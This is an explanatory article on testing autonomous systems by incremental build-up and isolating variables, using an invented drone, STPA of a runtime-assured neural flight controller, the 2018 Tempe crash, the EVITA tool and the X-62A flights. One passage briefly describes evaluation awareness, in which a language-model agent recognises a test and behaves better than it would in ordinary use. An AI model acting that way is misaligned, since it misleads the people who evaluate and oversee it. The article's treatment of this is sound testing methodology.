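# Testing autonomous systems by incremental build-up and isolation of variables

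## What incremental testing assumes, and what a decision-making system changes

Incremental testing means learning how a complicated system behaves by starting with simple, low-risk cases and adding to them a little at a time. Engineers use it on aircraft, road vehicles, robots and language-model agents. In a language-model agent, a language model (software that generates text) chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands. The method has two parts. Build-up means ordering the tests so that each adds a limited amount of difficulty, freedom or possible harm to what the team has already tested. Variable isolation means arranging the tests so that the team can attribute a change in behaviour to one condition or component.

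A factor is a condition that testers set, and its levels are the values it takes. Light is a factor, for example, and low sun and overcast are two of its levels. If a drone crosses a yard safely under overcast but hits a pipe in low sun, with the same wind and the same software, light is the likely cause. If the wind was also stronger in the second run, either change could be responsible. The two factors could also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, low sun might cause a collision only when the wind is strong.

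A small step usually serves both incremental build-up and isolation of variables, because it introduces few changes that could explain a new problem. But a step can be cautious without isolating a variable. If a team lowers a drone's speed and raises its altitude in the same test, it can't tell which change mattered.

### Where the method comes from

Test pilots have long used build-up to expand an aircraft's envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. They start from a region they already trust and work outward. Allan Jespersen, a test pilot school instructor writing in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2021), gives a sample plan that tests low normal acceleration (the load that a pilot feels in a tight turn) before high, small control inputs before large ones, and low airspeed before high. He then shows that small inputs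 are not always safer. The T-6B, a propeller-driven trainer, rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. If the pilot makes a full roll with a small sideways movement of the stick, the nose drops a long way while the aircraft is upside down, and the roll ends in a steep dive, so it is safer to try the larger input first. Tests should therefore progress from easier, less dangerous conditions to harder, more dangerous ones, even if that means starting with larger values of the variable being tested.

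Software engineers do something similar in integration testing. They test each module alone and then join modules a few at a time, so a fault that appears after a join is probably in the newest module or its connection to the rest. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) bases its test cycle on breaking the mission and the system into parts and testing iteratively. It compares testing artificial intelligence (AI) components to testing an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem before installation and keep evaluating in the complete aircraft. AI components need the same treatment because some interactions appear only when the whole system is running.

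The statistical methods come from designed experiments. Ronald Fisher developed much of the theory in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station where soil, weather and fertiliser all affected a crop at once. The experimenter chooses the factors and levels beforehand, assigns treatments to plots at random and repeats each one, which lets her separate the effect of a fertiliser from differences in the soil. Fisher often varied several factors together in a design that still let him estimate their effects separately, so isolating variables does not always require changing only one per test.

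### Automatic and autonomous systems

An autonomous system selects its own actions in response to what it observes, without continuous human control, unlike an aircraft flown by a test pilot, a software module run on inputs its tester supplies, or a plot of wheat that stays in place. An automatic system carries out a sequence or response that people settled in advance, as when an autopilot holds a set altitude or a drone flies a fixed list of positions. The boundary between the two is not sharp. The Department of Defense excludes "automatic systems without complex rules" from its guidance, but includes machines that run on complex programmed rules as well as those that use machine learning. As a rough practical test, a system is automatic for the tester's purposes if she could write down, before the run, where it will be and what it will be doing at each minute.

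Autonomy is also distinct from AI. The department uses "autonomy" to mean delegating a task to a machine, and treats AI as one way of carrying out the task. Testers can therefore judge an AI component largely by its own performance, such as how often it recognises an obstacle, but they have to judge the autonomous system by whether it accomplishes its mission.

The amount of human involvement can change during a single run. The department describes a ground vehicle that navigates alone on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a remote operator to steer it past. Testers have to examine the driving, the handover and the return to autonomous control, as well as what happens when the vehicle relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

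### An invented drone and its decision loop

Suppose a small four-rotor drone inspects an industrial site with storage tanks and pipe racks. This example and its figures are invented. An operator gives the drone a list of twelve inspection points, a map of the site boundary and no-fly areas, and permission to take off. The drone must photograph each point and land with at least 25% of its battery charge remaining.

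The drone has these main parts:

- Its sensors are a camera, a laser rangefinder, a satellite-navigation receiver, motion sensors and a battery gauge.
- Its position estimate is the output of software that combines satellite fixes, motion readings and visible landmarks to calculate where the drone is.
- Its route planner takes that position, the map, nearby obstacles and the remaining charge, and selects the next inspection point and a path to it.
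- Its flight controller converts the path into motor speeds.

The operator controls the list of points and the boundary, and can command the drone to land. The drone decides the order of the points, the path between them, whether to move closer and retake a blurred photograph, how to get round an obstacle missing from the map, and when to abandon the remaining points and return. With twelve points, it has 479,001,600 possible orders to choose from.

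Engineers often describe such a system with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making that US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. In the observe stage, sensors turn physical signals into digital information, and software filters out some of the noise. In the orient stage, the system uses its stored map, settings and mission to interpret this information. For example, it may identify a patch of laser returns as a pipe three metres ahead. In the decide stage, it chooses an action, and in the act stage, it carries that action out, which for the drone usually means moving. The movement changes what the sensors receive, and the loop begins again.

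Errors pass from one stage of this loop to the next. If low sun dazzles the drone's camera, the position software may lose its landmarks and place the drone a metre from its true position. The planner then plots a route between two pipes that is a metre off, and the flight controller follows it accurately into one of them. Both the planner and the flight controller would pass separate tests with correct inputs. The Department of Defense warns that integrated systems can fail even though their components function, and that testers can overestimate a system when they give its components only ideal inputs. The failure is also hard to trace from outside. A tester can measure the observe and act stages, where the system interacts with the physical world, but the orient and decide stages take place entirely in software, so she needs a record of the software's internal states to follow them.

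The loop also distinguishes open-loop tests from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the system's actions do not change what it encounters next. For example, the team might replay sensor recordings from an earlier flight and note which routes the planner selects, without flying a drone. Every version of the planner receives the same input, so the versions are easy to compare. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions do change what it encounters next, as they do in a real flight or in a simulator that recalculates the scene after every move. Only a closed-loop test can show how errors accumulate, because in a replay, a planner that steers slightly too close to the pipes still receives recordings from a flight that stayed farther away.

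### Programmed and learned policies

A system's policy is the rule by which it turns observations into actions. Engineers write a programmed policy themselves. For instance, the drone's planner could estimate the energy each possible route would use and choose the one that uses the least. A learned policy comes from training, in which a procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that supervised learning gives the model a known correct output for each training input. Reinforcement learning applies where the model must make a sequence of choices to reach a goal, and there is no known correct output for each choice. The tester faces the same difficulty. She can mark an obstacle detector right or wrong on every image, but whether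 a left turn at the second tank was correct may depend on how the rest of the flight went.

A tester can read a programmed policy and look for where its output changes. The parameters of a learned policy, which may number in the billions in a language model, generally have no clear meaning in terms of inputs and outputs. For this reason, the Department of Defense regards AI made only of human-written rules as "just software" from a tester's point of view, with no new difficulty in moving from component to system. That seems too optimistic, because even though testers can read the rules, a programmed planner still determines which surroundings the drone will encounter when it runs.

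### Five assumptions

Build-up and variable isolation rest on five assumptions, which hold tolerably well for an aircraft whose pilot flies to a written plan.

One assumption is that the tester sets the conditions. Suppose the invented planner is comparing the energy needed for two routes round a tank. The western route is sheltered and takes 200 units. The eastern route leads into the morning sun and takes 180 units plus 5 for every metre per second of wind. A tester raises the wind from 3 to 5 metres per second to learn about the effect of wind alone. But the eastern route now needs 205 units instead of 195, so the drone switches to the western one, which also removes the sun's glare from its camera. The tester still controls how the run begins, but the system's choices help determine the conditions after that.

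The method also assumes that repeating a test gives the same result. Even a piloted aircraft can violate this assumption. Art Tomassetti, chairman of the Flight Test Safety Committee, recalls a flight-control engineer using the phrase "non-unique solution" for a digital control system in which the same stick movement might move the aileron one time and the horizontal stabiliser the next. In an autonomous system, a small difference in sensor noise or timing can change a decision, which puts the system in different surroundings and leads to further differences. Many language models also choose their words partly at random. A single success is therefore weak evidence. If a drone fails on one flight in ten, for example, it will still complete three flights in a row about 73% of the time.

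Testers also assume that a system behaves similarly under similar conditions. The forces on an aircraft change smoothly with speed over much of its flight envelope, so engineers can infer a good deal about the speeds between two they have tested. A system that chooses between actions can change its behaviour abruptly. The invented drone, for example, flies east of the tank in a wind of 3.9 metres per second and west of it at 4.1. Testers can calculate where a programmed planner will switch, but a learned planner may have no equation they can use to do this. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It puts the number of possible combinations of conditions for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions. A team can test only a tiny share of these, and what it can conclude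 about the rest depends on how similarly the system behaves under neighbouring conditions.

Incremental testing also assumes that one run does not affect the next. Jespersen points out that human pilots already violate this assumption. The T-38C, a jet trainer, responds sluggishly in pitch at low speed and very sensitively at high speed, so a pilot who gets used to large stick movements in the slow tests may overstress the aircraft in the fast ones. A system that continues to learn while in use raises the same problem. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could change its behaviour on any brown ground. The department notes that such learning is not yet widespread. Even without it, a saved map or a file left over from an earlier run is enough to make the results depend on the order of the tests.

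The remaining assumption is that the system does not respond to the test itself. An aircraft's wing produces the same lift whether or not engineers are recording it. A policy that acts on observations can also act on traces of the test. The invented drone, for example, might follow a safety net that its rangefinder registers as a wall, and the industrial site will have no net. Language-model agents can also have evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. Good behaviour under test may then not carry over to ordinary use.

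For some autonomous systems, the only doubtful assumption is that the tester sets the conditions. A survey boat, for example, might use a smooth programmed formula to choose its course and speed from the depth and current, with its memory cleared before every run. Under the same conditions it follows nearly the same track, a slightly stronger current shifts that track slightly, and nothing in the formula refers to signs of a test. But the boat chooses which water it crosses, so its testers don't fully control the depths and currents it meets. They can keep most of their usual methods if they record the actual depths and currents and analyse the results by those instead of the planned conditions.

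## Mapping the parts of the system and how they affect each other

Before testing an autonomous system, engineers can map its components, the signals that pass between them, what each component relies on its neighbours to do, and the outside conditions that affect each one. They use the map to decide which connections to test and which signals to record.

A component gets its own entry if the team can replace it or switch it off separately. For each signal, the team also notes the units, how often it arrives, and what the receiving component does when the signal is late or missing. The table below is a short map of the invented drone, with invented figures.

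| Component | Receives | Sends | Relies on | Outside conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Light, laser reflections, satellite signals, motion, battery voltage | Images, distances, satellite fixes, motion readings, charge | One clock for all time stamps | Low sun, dust, steel that blocks satellite signals |
| Position estimate | Images, satellite fixes, motion readings | Position, ten times a second | Visible landmarks; readings less than 0.2 seconds old | Low sun, equipment that workers have moved |
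| Route planner | Position, distances, site map, charge, inspection points | Path | A position correct to within 0.5 metres; a flight controller that can follow any path | Wind, new obstacles |
| Flight controller | Path, motion readings | Motor speeds | A path without turns too tight for the drone | Gusts, cold battery |
| Operator | Video, position, warnings | Inspection points, boundary, command to land | Warnings early enough to act on | Distraction, loss of radio contact |

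The "Relies on" column is often the most useful, because the engineers who built one component may never have told the others what it relies on. In the low-sun collision described earlier, the drone's position was a metre off, twice the error the planner in this table can tolerate.

Some links between parts don't appear on a wiring diagram. If the planner and the position software share a processor, a long route calculation delays the next position update. The drone's movement is also a link, since a turn towards the sun changes the camera's images.

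### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

A map of how a system's parts connect doesn't show which connections are dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for commands that would be dangerous in their context, even if no part has broken. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman has runtime assurance, a separate monitor that limits or overrides the network's commands when the aircraft nears the lead or the edge of the test area. A safety pilot on board can also take over.

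Engineers usually carry out STPA in four steps:

1. They list the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Hobbs and colleagues listed five losses, including injury, damage to the aircraft and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They then identified six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and wrote a safety constraint for each. They counted the loss of test data as a hazard, partly because pilots would have to take the risk of flying again.
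2. They draw the control structure, which shows what commands each part gives and what feedback it receives. In Have Leash, the network sends its desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the monitor, which passes them on or changes them. A selector then chooses between the monitor's output and the safety pilot's commands. The airframe reports the positions of both aircraft back to the network, the monitor and the pilot.
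3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. A part could give a command in the wrong situation, fail to give one that the situation requires, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. The monitor, for example, might send a command to avoid the lead aircraft too late.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command. The monitor's command could be late because the monitor and selector have fallen out of step, or because the calculation has overrun its time slot. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required the two parts to use the same clock, and the monitor to finish its calculation within a portion of the slot.

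In their analysis, Hobbs and colleagues found that the map needed six more signals, two of which carry data to the flight recorder. They also found a hazard that can occur even when no part is broken. If someone switches the monitor off and then on again when the aircraft has already crossed the boundary, the monitor may fail to send the command needed to keep the aircraft inside. They required the control panel to check for this and warn the crew first.

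STPA is less informative about the inside of the neural network. The only cause that Hobbs and colleagues give for an unsafe command from the network is training that didn't account for safety constraints. They propose penalising unsafe behaviour during training, running the monitor during training, or both. The analysis doesn't predict which situations would lead the network to give an unsafe command, so testers still have to run the network to find them. Because Have Leash was hypothetical, Hobbs and colleagues also had no flight results to compare with their list of hazards and causes.

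### Testing parts alone and then together

Once a team has a map, it can separate the system at one of the links and test the parts on either side. A stub is a simple stand-in that sends a component the signals it would normally receive from a neighbour. To test the monitor, the Have Leash plan replaces the neural network with a scripted controller. The script can be written to fly towards the lead aircraft, which a well-trained network might do too rarely to test the monitor well. The lead aircraft can also be a simulation on the ground that sends its position to the wingman, so the two cannot collide.

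The drone's team could test the flight controller with a stub that sends it a fixed square path, and then connect the real planner. If the drone starts to wobble, the team puts the stub back. If the wobble then stops, something about the planner's paths triggers it. The fault could still be in the flight controller, which may be unable to follow sharp turns that it should handle.

Recorded inputs contain errors that nobody would think to write into a stub. The team could record the position estimates from a flight in low sun and feed them to the planner, first unchanged and then delayed by half a second. Any difference in the planner's output would come from the delay, provided the planner always gives the same output for the same input.

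Results from separate tests carry over to the whole drone only if its components affect each other solely through the links on the map. Engineers can help meet this condition with code isolation, which gives each program its own memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, and lets programs exchange data only through defined channels. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation and gives the separation of critical from noncritical software as an example. On the drone, isolation would stop a fault in the program that sorts photographs from corrupting the flight controller's memory, and would reduce the retesting needed after a change to the photograph program. But isolation can't remove links through the physical world. If a new version of the planner chooses tighter turns, they will be harder for the flight controller to execute, even if the two programs are well isolated.

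To trace a failure through connected parts, testers need a log of what each part received, calculated and sent. The Department of Defense includes such logging under "cognitive instrumentation". For the drone, the log would hold each position estimate and its uncertainty, the routes the planner compared, the energy it expected each to use, and the route it chose, all with time stamps from one clock. If a learned planner doesn't produce a list of compared routes, the team can save the planner's exact inputs, outputs and software version to rerun the same decision.

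Logging can affect the system because it takes processor time. Hobbs and colleagues require engineers to check that the network can finish its calculation and send its data to the recorder within the same time slot. Otherwise the recorder may miss the data, or the logging may delay a command.

### Why parts that pass their own tests fail together

Small delays can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the drone flies at 4 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its engineers have set it to stop for any pipe within 4 metres, which leaves 2 metres, or half a second, for delays. The sensors, position software, planner and flight controller each have a limit of 0.2 seconds and each take 0.15, so all four pass. Together they take 0.6 seconds, during which the drone travels 2.4 metres. It has only 1.6 metres left in which to brake, and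 it hits the pipe at about 1.8 metres per second. (These figures are invented.)

Noise that is harmless in one component can also cause problems in the next. The drone's position estimate might jump by 0.3 metres between readings and still meet its specification. If two routes need almost the same energy, each jump could make the planner switch from one to the other, and the drone would hover between them while its battery ran down. A test with smooth, artificial positions would not reveal this. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem in Have Leash, where a protection system returns control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds certain flight limits. Near a limit, noise could make the protection system end a test even though the aircraft has not exceeded the limit.

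Engineers can also make wrong assumptions about a neighbouring component. When the drone's position software loses its landmarks, it might repeat the last position with its old time stamp. If the planner's engineers expected it to send nothing, the planner will treat the old position as new. Mismatched units can cause the same kind of error. If one part of an aircraft sends a speed command in feet per second and the next reads it as knots, a command to fly at 300 knots (about 506 feet per second) becomes a command to fly at 506 knots.

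### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

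The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
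| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its classification and its past positions. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using the object's past positions. It therefore predicted that a woman walking steadily across the road would either stay still or move with the traffic. The software also did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing this.

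Examining the link between the classifier and the path predictor would have exposed the problem of changing classifications, because the predictor relied on each object keeping one label. A tester could have checked this by feeding the predictor real classifier output from night driving. The lost history is a problem in the link that supplies past positions to the predictor. The tester could have exposed it by taking a recording of an object moving steadily sideways, changing only its label halfway through, and checking whether the predicted path changed.

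By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the woman as planned. Avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's software allowed, and in such emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could cause a violent, unnecessary manoeuvre. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

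A map that included the operator would have exposed this problem at the link from the driving system to her. The system relied on her to brake during the delay but sent her no signal that it had started. She was looking down until about a second before impact.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have acted as a backup, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. A map would show the first conflict as a link between the radars and the second as two systems sending commands to the same brakes. It would also show that disabling the factory system removed the only path from a detected obstacle to the brakes that did not depend on Uber's software or the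 operator.

Uber had reasons for both the one-second delay and the disabled braking, but together they left the operator as the only protection during that second. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. A team that reviewed each decision separately could have missed their combined effect.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car's factory braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority, so that both systems could run together. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the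 delay. In Uber's simulation of a September 2018 version of the software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. How much each change contributed can't be determined from a single simulation of the new software.

### When several autonomous systems react to each other

If two autonomous systems share a space, the map of each should include the other. Suppose a second drone works at the industrial site, and each drone's planner relies on other aircraft holding their course. If they meet head-on between two tanks, both may turn towards the same side and collide. A test against a drone on a fixed path would miss this, because that drone would not turn.

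*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with cars. In its example, an autonomous car avoids a vehicle that follows a preset program. When both vehicles are autonomous, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide. Cavaleri and colleagues built EVITA, a program that searches for such situations in simulation.

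EVITA counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely reason. It tests two driving systems. Baidu Apollo, an industrial system, records a reason for each new plan, and EVITA can use that reason directly. FrenetiX, a research system, makes a new plan at every step even when nothing needs to change, so EVITA compares each plan with the previous one and adds up the distances between the car's planned positions at each future moment. If the total exceeds a threshold and another vehicle is close by, EVITA counts an interaction.

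The search begins with ten random scenarios. Each sets the starting positions, speeds and destinations of two to eight vehicles. For Apollo, each scenario has two to five vehicles and also sets the timing of the traffic lights. EVITA simulates the scenarios and creates new ones by altering and combining those that rank highest. It ranks scenarios higher for having more interactions, a mix of interactions that differs from earlier scenarios, and fewer vehicles. Having fewer vehicles makes a failure easier to understand, because fewer of them could have caused it.

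Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier program that also runs several autonomous vehicles but searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules. They used five highway and suburban road networks for FrenetiX and one urban network for Apollo, and repeated each experiment ten times. With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions and more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five networks. With Apollo, it found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, compared with DoppelTest's 30 collisions of four kinds. EVITA's scenarios also tended to involve fewer vehicles.

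Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results fit this conclusion poorly, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions there but fewer kinds of collision. Since both programs run several autonomous vehicles, the comparison doesn't measure how many of these collisions a test with only one autonomous vehicle would have missed. Each experiment also used copies of a single driving system, so the results are weak evidence of how different manufacturers' vehicles would react to each other.

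EVITA can also count an interaction when a FrenetiX car changes its plan for an unrelated reason while another vehicle is near. Cavaleri and colleagues accepted some such errors to keep the search fast, and found in a sample of results that they made little difference. A tester could check the cause of an individual collision more directly by removing the other vehicle, rerunning the scenario with everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the car still changes its path.

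## Ordering the tests from simple to complex

A team that has mapped its system still has to decide which tests to run first. "From simple to complex" can mean several things, because a test campaign can build up along at least five dimensions:

- Fidelity is how closely the test environment reproduces the conditions of real use. A simulator with perfect sensors has low fidelity, and a flight at the drone's own industrial site has high fidelity.
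- The environment can become more difficult, with stronger wind, lower sun or narrower gaps between pipes.
- The test can include more components, from the planner alone to the complete drone and its operator.
- The system can have more freedom of action. A drone that visits its inspection points in a fixed order decides less than one that also chooses the order.
- The possible harm can grow, from a wrong number in a log to a broken pipe or an injured worker.

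A team that raises several of these at once will struggle to explain a failure. Suppose the example drone's planner has done well when tested alone in a simulator, with light wind and a fixed order of points. The team then takes the complete drone to the real site on a windy day and lets it choose the order, and it hits a pipe. The possible harm has also gone up, but that seldom causes a failure by itself. The other four changes (the site, the wind, the extra components and the freedom to choose the order) could be responsible alone or in any combination, which makes 15 possible explanations. If the team had raised only the wind, there would be one possible explanation apart from chance.

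Some dimensions unavoidably rise together. The first real flight increases both fidelity and possible harm, because a real drone can fall on someone. The team can compensate by lowering another dimension, such as by flying over an empty field. The team also doesn't have to start low on every dimension. A simulated crash does almost no harm, so the drone can choose its own route in a simulator long before it does so in the air. A team that restricts the drone's choice of route in simulation as well as in flight will discover bad route choices late.

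### The Department of Defense's test cycle

Tests that cover huge numbers of situations have to simplify each one, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many situations. The Department of Defense therefore recommends a cycle that alternates between the two kinds. The drone figures below are invented.

1. Testers run many cheap tests on the key components. A simulator that runs faster than real time can put a component through far more situations than anyone could stage. The drone's team might simulate 10,000 approaches to a pipe rack with different gaps, winds and sun positions.
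2. They select the most informative conditions. A test adds little if the team already knows that the system will fail or easily succeed. If the simulated drone gets through nearly every gap wider than 3 metres and almost none narrower than 1 metre, the team concentrates on the gaps in between.
3. They run a few high-fidelity tests under those conditions. The drone might make 20 flights through a real 2-metre gap.
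4. They compare the results. Suppose the simulator predicted a 90% success rate. If the drone gets through 17 times out of 20, there is no sign of a problem, because a true rate of 90% would produce 17 or fewer successes about a third of the time. It would produce 12 or fewer only about once in 2,400 sets of flights, so 12 successes would mean that the simulator is very probably wrong.
5. If the results conflict, they repair the model. The department says that a conflict usually comes from a flaw in the cheap tests' models or assumptions. After the repair, testers rerun the large batch to correct its results.
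6. If the results agree, they widen the scope and begin again. They can add components, harder conditions or both. The department's example starts with a target detector and its camera, moves on to all the software that perceives the surroundings, and ends with the complete vehicle or a team of vehicles.

The second step is the weak point, because testers choose conditions using a model they haven't yet checked. Suppose the simulated laser rangefinder always detects thin pipes and the real one often misses them. Racks of thin pipes will then look easy in simulation, and the team will have no reason to fly there. The team can guard against this by using some of its real flights to test randomly chosen conditions, including ones that look easy.

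The comparison in the fourth step is also coarse, because a few accurate runs can expose a badly wrong simulator but can easily miss a moderate error. If the drone's true success rate were 80% instead of the predicted 90%, it would still get through at least 17 times out of 20 in about 41% of such tests.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force has tested learned policies in stages on the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that software can make it handle like other aircraft. Most of the early work was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). ACE focused on dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre at close range to get into a firing position. ACE's term for the software that flies the aircraft is "AI agent".

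According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents practised in "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations contained no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team had to add one before live flight. A policy trained without such a rule may win with turns that would break a real aircraft, so its earlier victories are weak evidence of how well it would fight within the airframe's limits.

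In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, test pilot Gregory Search (2025) writes that teams tested the software in simulation, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real equipment to a simulated aircraft, and then in live flight. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes the same three stages in *Autonomy for the World* and adds that an agent had to reach set scores before it flew.

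ACE had also planned a stage with small-scale aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped it and went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more. This was a large step in both fidelity and possible harm, but an onboard safety pilot who could take control and, at first, the use of simulated opponents made it smaller. The Air Force Research Laboratory, whose own agents shared the aircraft, reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents.

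In September 2023, the X-62A moved on to real opponents, flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, including nose-to-nose approaches. An agent on the defensive is mostly trying to escape, so the human behind it presumably had more control over the distance between them. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official Air Force account, that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second apart.

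The agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, which gave them a good deal of freedom in how they flew, but they had much less to work out about their surroundings. According to Search, the agent received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a combat aircraft would have to infer it from its sensors. The flights therefore did not test sensing, but they were easier to interpret because a radar error could not cause a bad manoeuvre.

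Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight. (Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may be higher.) Some changes took less than a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Such fast repair is useful, but it complicates the build-up, because a success on an early flight is evidence about a later version of the software only if the team has checked that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour.

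Simulation and flight did not fully agree. After the December 2022 flights, the programme's manager said the team had met "some differences" from the simulated results but no major problems, and did not say what the differences were. Shield AI describes one difference. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made live engagements difficult. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limited closing speed according to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no measurements.

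These accounts come almost entirely from people who took part. The Air Force says that safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials withheld the results on security grounds, and without knowing how many engagements there were and how demanding each was, nobody outside the programme can estimate a failure rate. The flights are good evidence that a team can bring a learned policy from simulation to close-range flight with a human ready to intervene. They are weaker evidence that the order of the tests helped, because no similar campaign used a different order.

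Live sensing came later, in April 2026, when a campaign called HAVE HEAT gave an agent data from an infrared sensor and had it intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, as does Lockheed Martin, which supplied the sensor. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfight tests while the AI flew. HAVE HEAT therefore raised the fidelity of the agent's observations, on a task that was probably simpler than a dogfight. If an intercept had gone wrong, the sensor data would have been an obvious thing to check.

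Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules. These tests followed flights in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that software that enforces safety limits completed all 14 of its test points on those flights.

### Surrogates and partly simulated tests

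The X-62A is a surrogate, a vehicle that stands in for the one that will eventually carry the software. The Air Force plans to apply what it learns from the X-62A to uncrewed aircraft. A good surrogate has well-understood handling and instruments, so when something odd happens, the new software is a more likely cause than the airframe. The Department of Defense suggests testing first on a simulated aircraft, then on a small, cheap drone, then on a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally on the intended vehicle. Common interfaces let the team move the same software from each to the next.

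Surrogates can also make a destructive test recoverable. A missile on a test range carries a flight termination system, which ends the flight if the missile strays. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes an autonomous version that applies programmed rules to its satellite position, without waiting for a person to send the command. On 13 September 2025, a crewed NASA aircraft carried the system in place of a missile and deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The system issued the termination command after each crossing and when the team simulated a loss of satellite signal. It also switched itself off after passing a set gate, as its rules required. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

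That flight tested the rules and the signals between the parts, but it did not expose the equipment to a missile's acceleration, heat or vibration. Agte and colleagues note that the mounting differed from a missile's but the data flows were the same, so the results are much stronger evidence for the decision logic than for the hardware's ability to survive a launch.

A team can also mix real and simulated elements in one test. In military testing, "live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated forces that software controls. A live, virtual and constructive test combines them, for example by having a real aircraft evade a missile that exists only as data. The aircraft's motion is realistic, but the missile can't hit it.

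Lockheed Martin (2024) used this arrangement with an L-29 jet trainer, which flew eight test cases per flight against a virtual opponent. The agent commanded headings, speeds and altitudes, so it had less freedom than the ACE agents, which controlled the stick and throttle.

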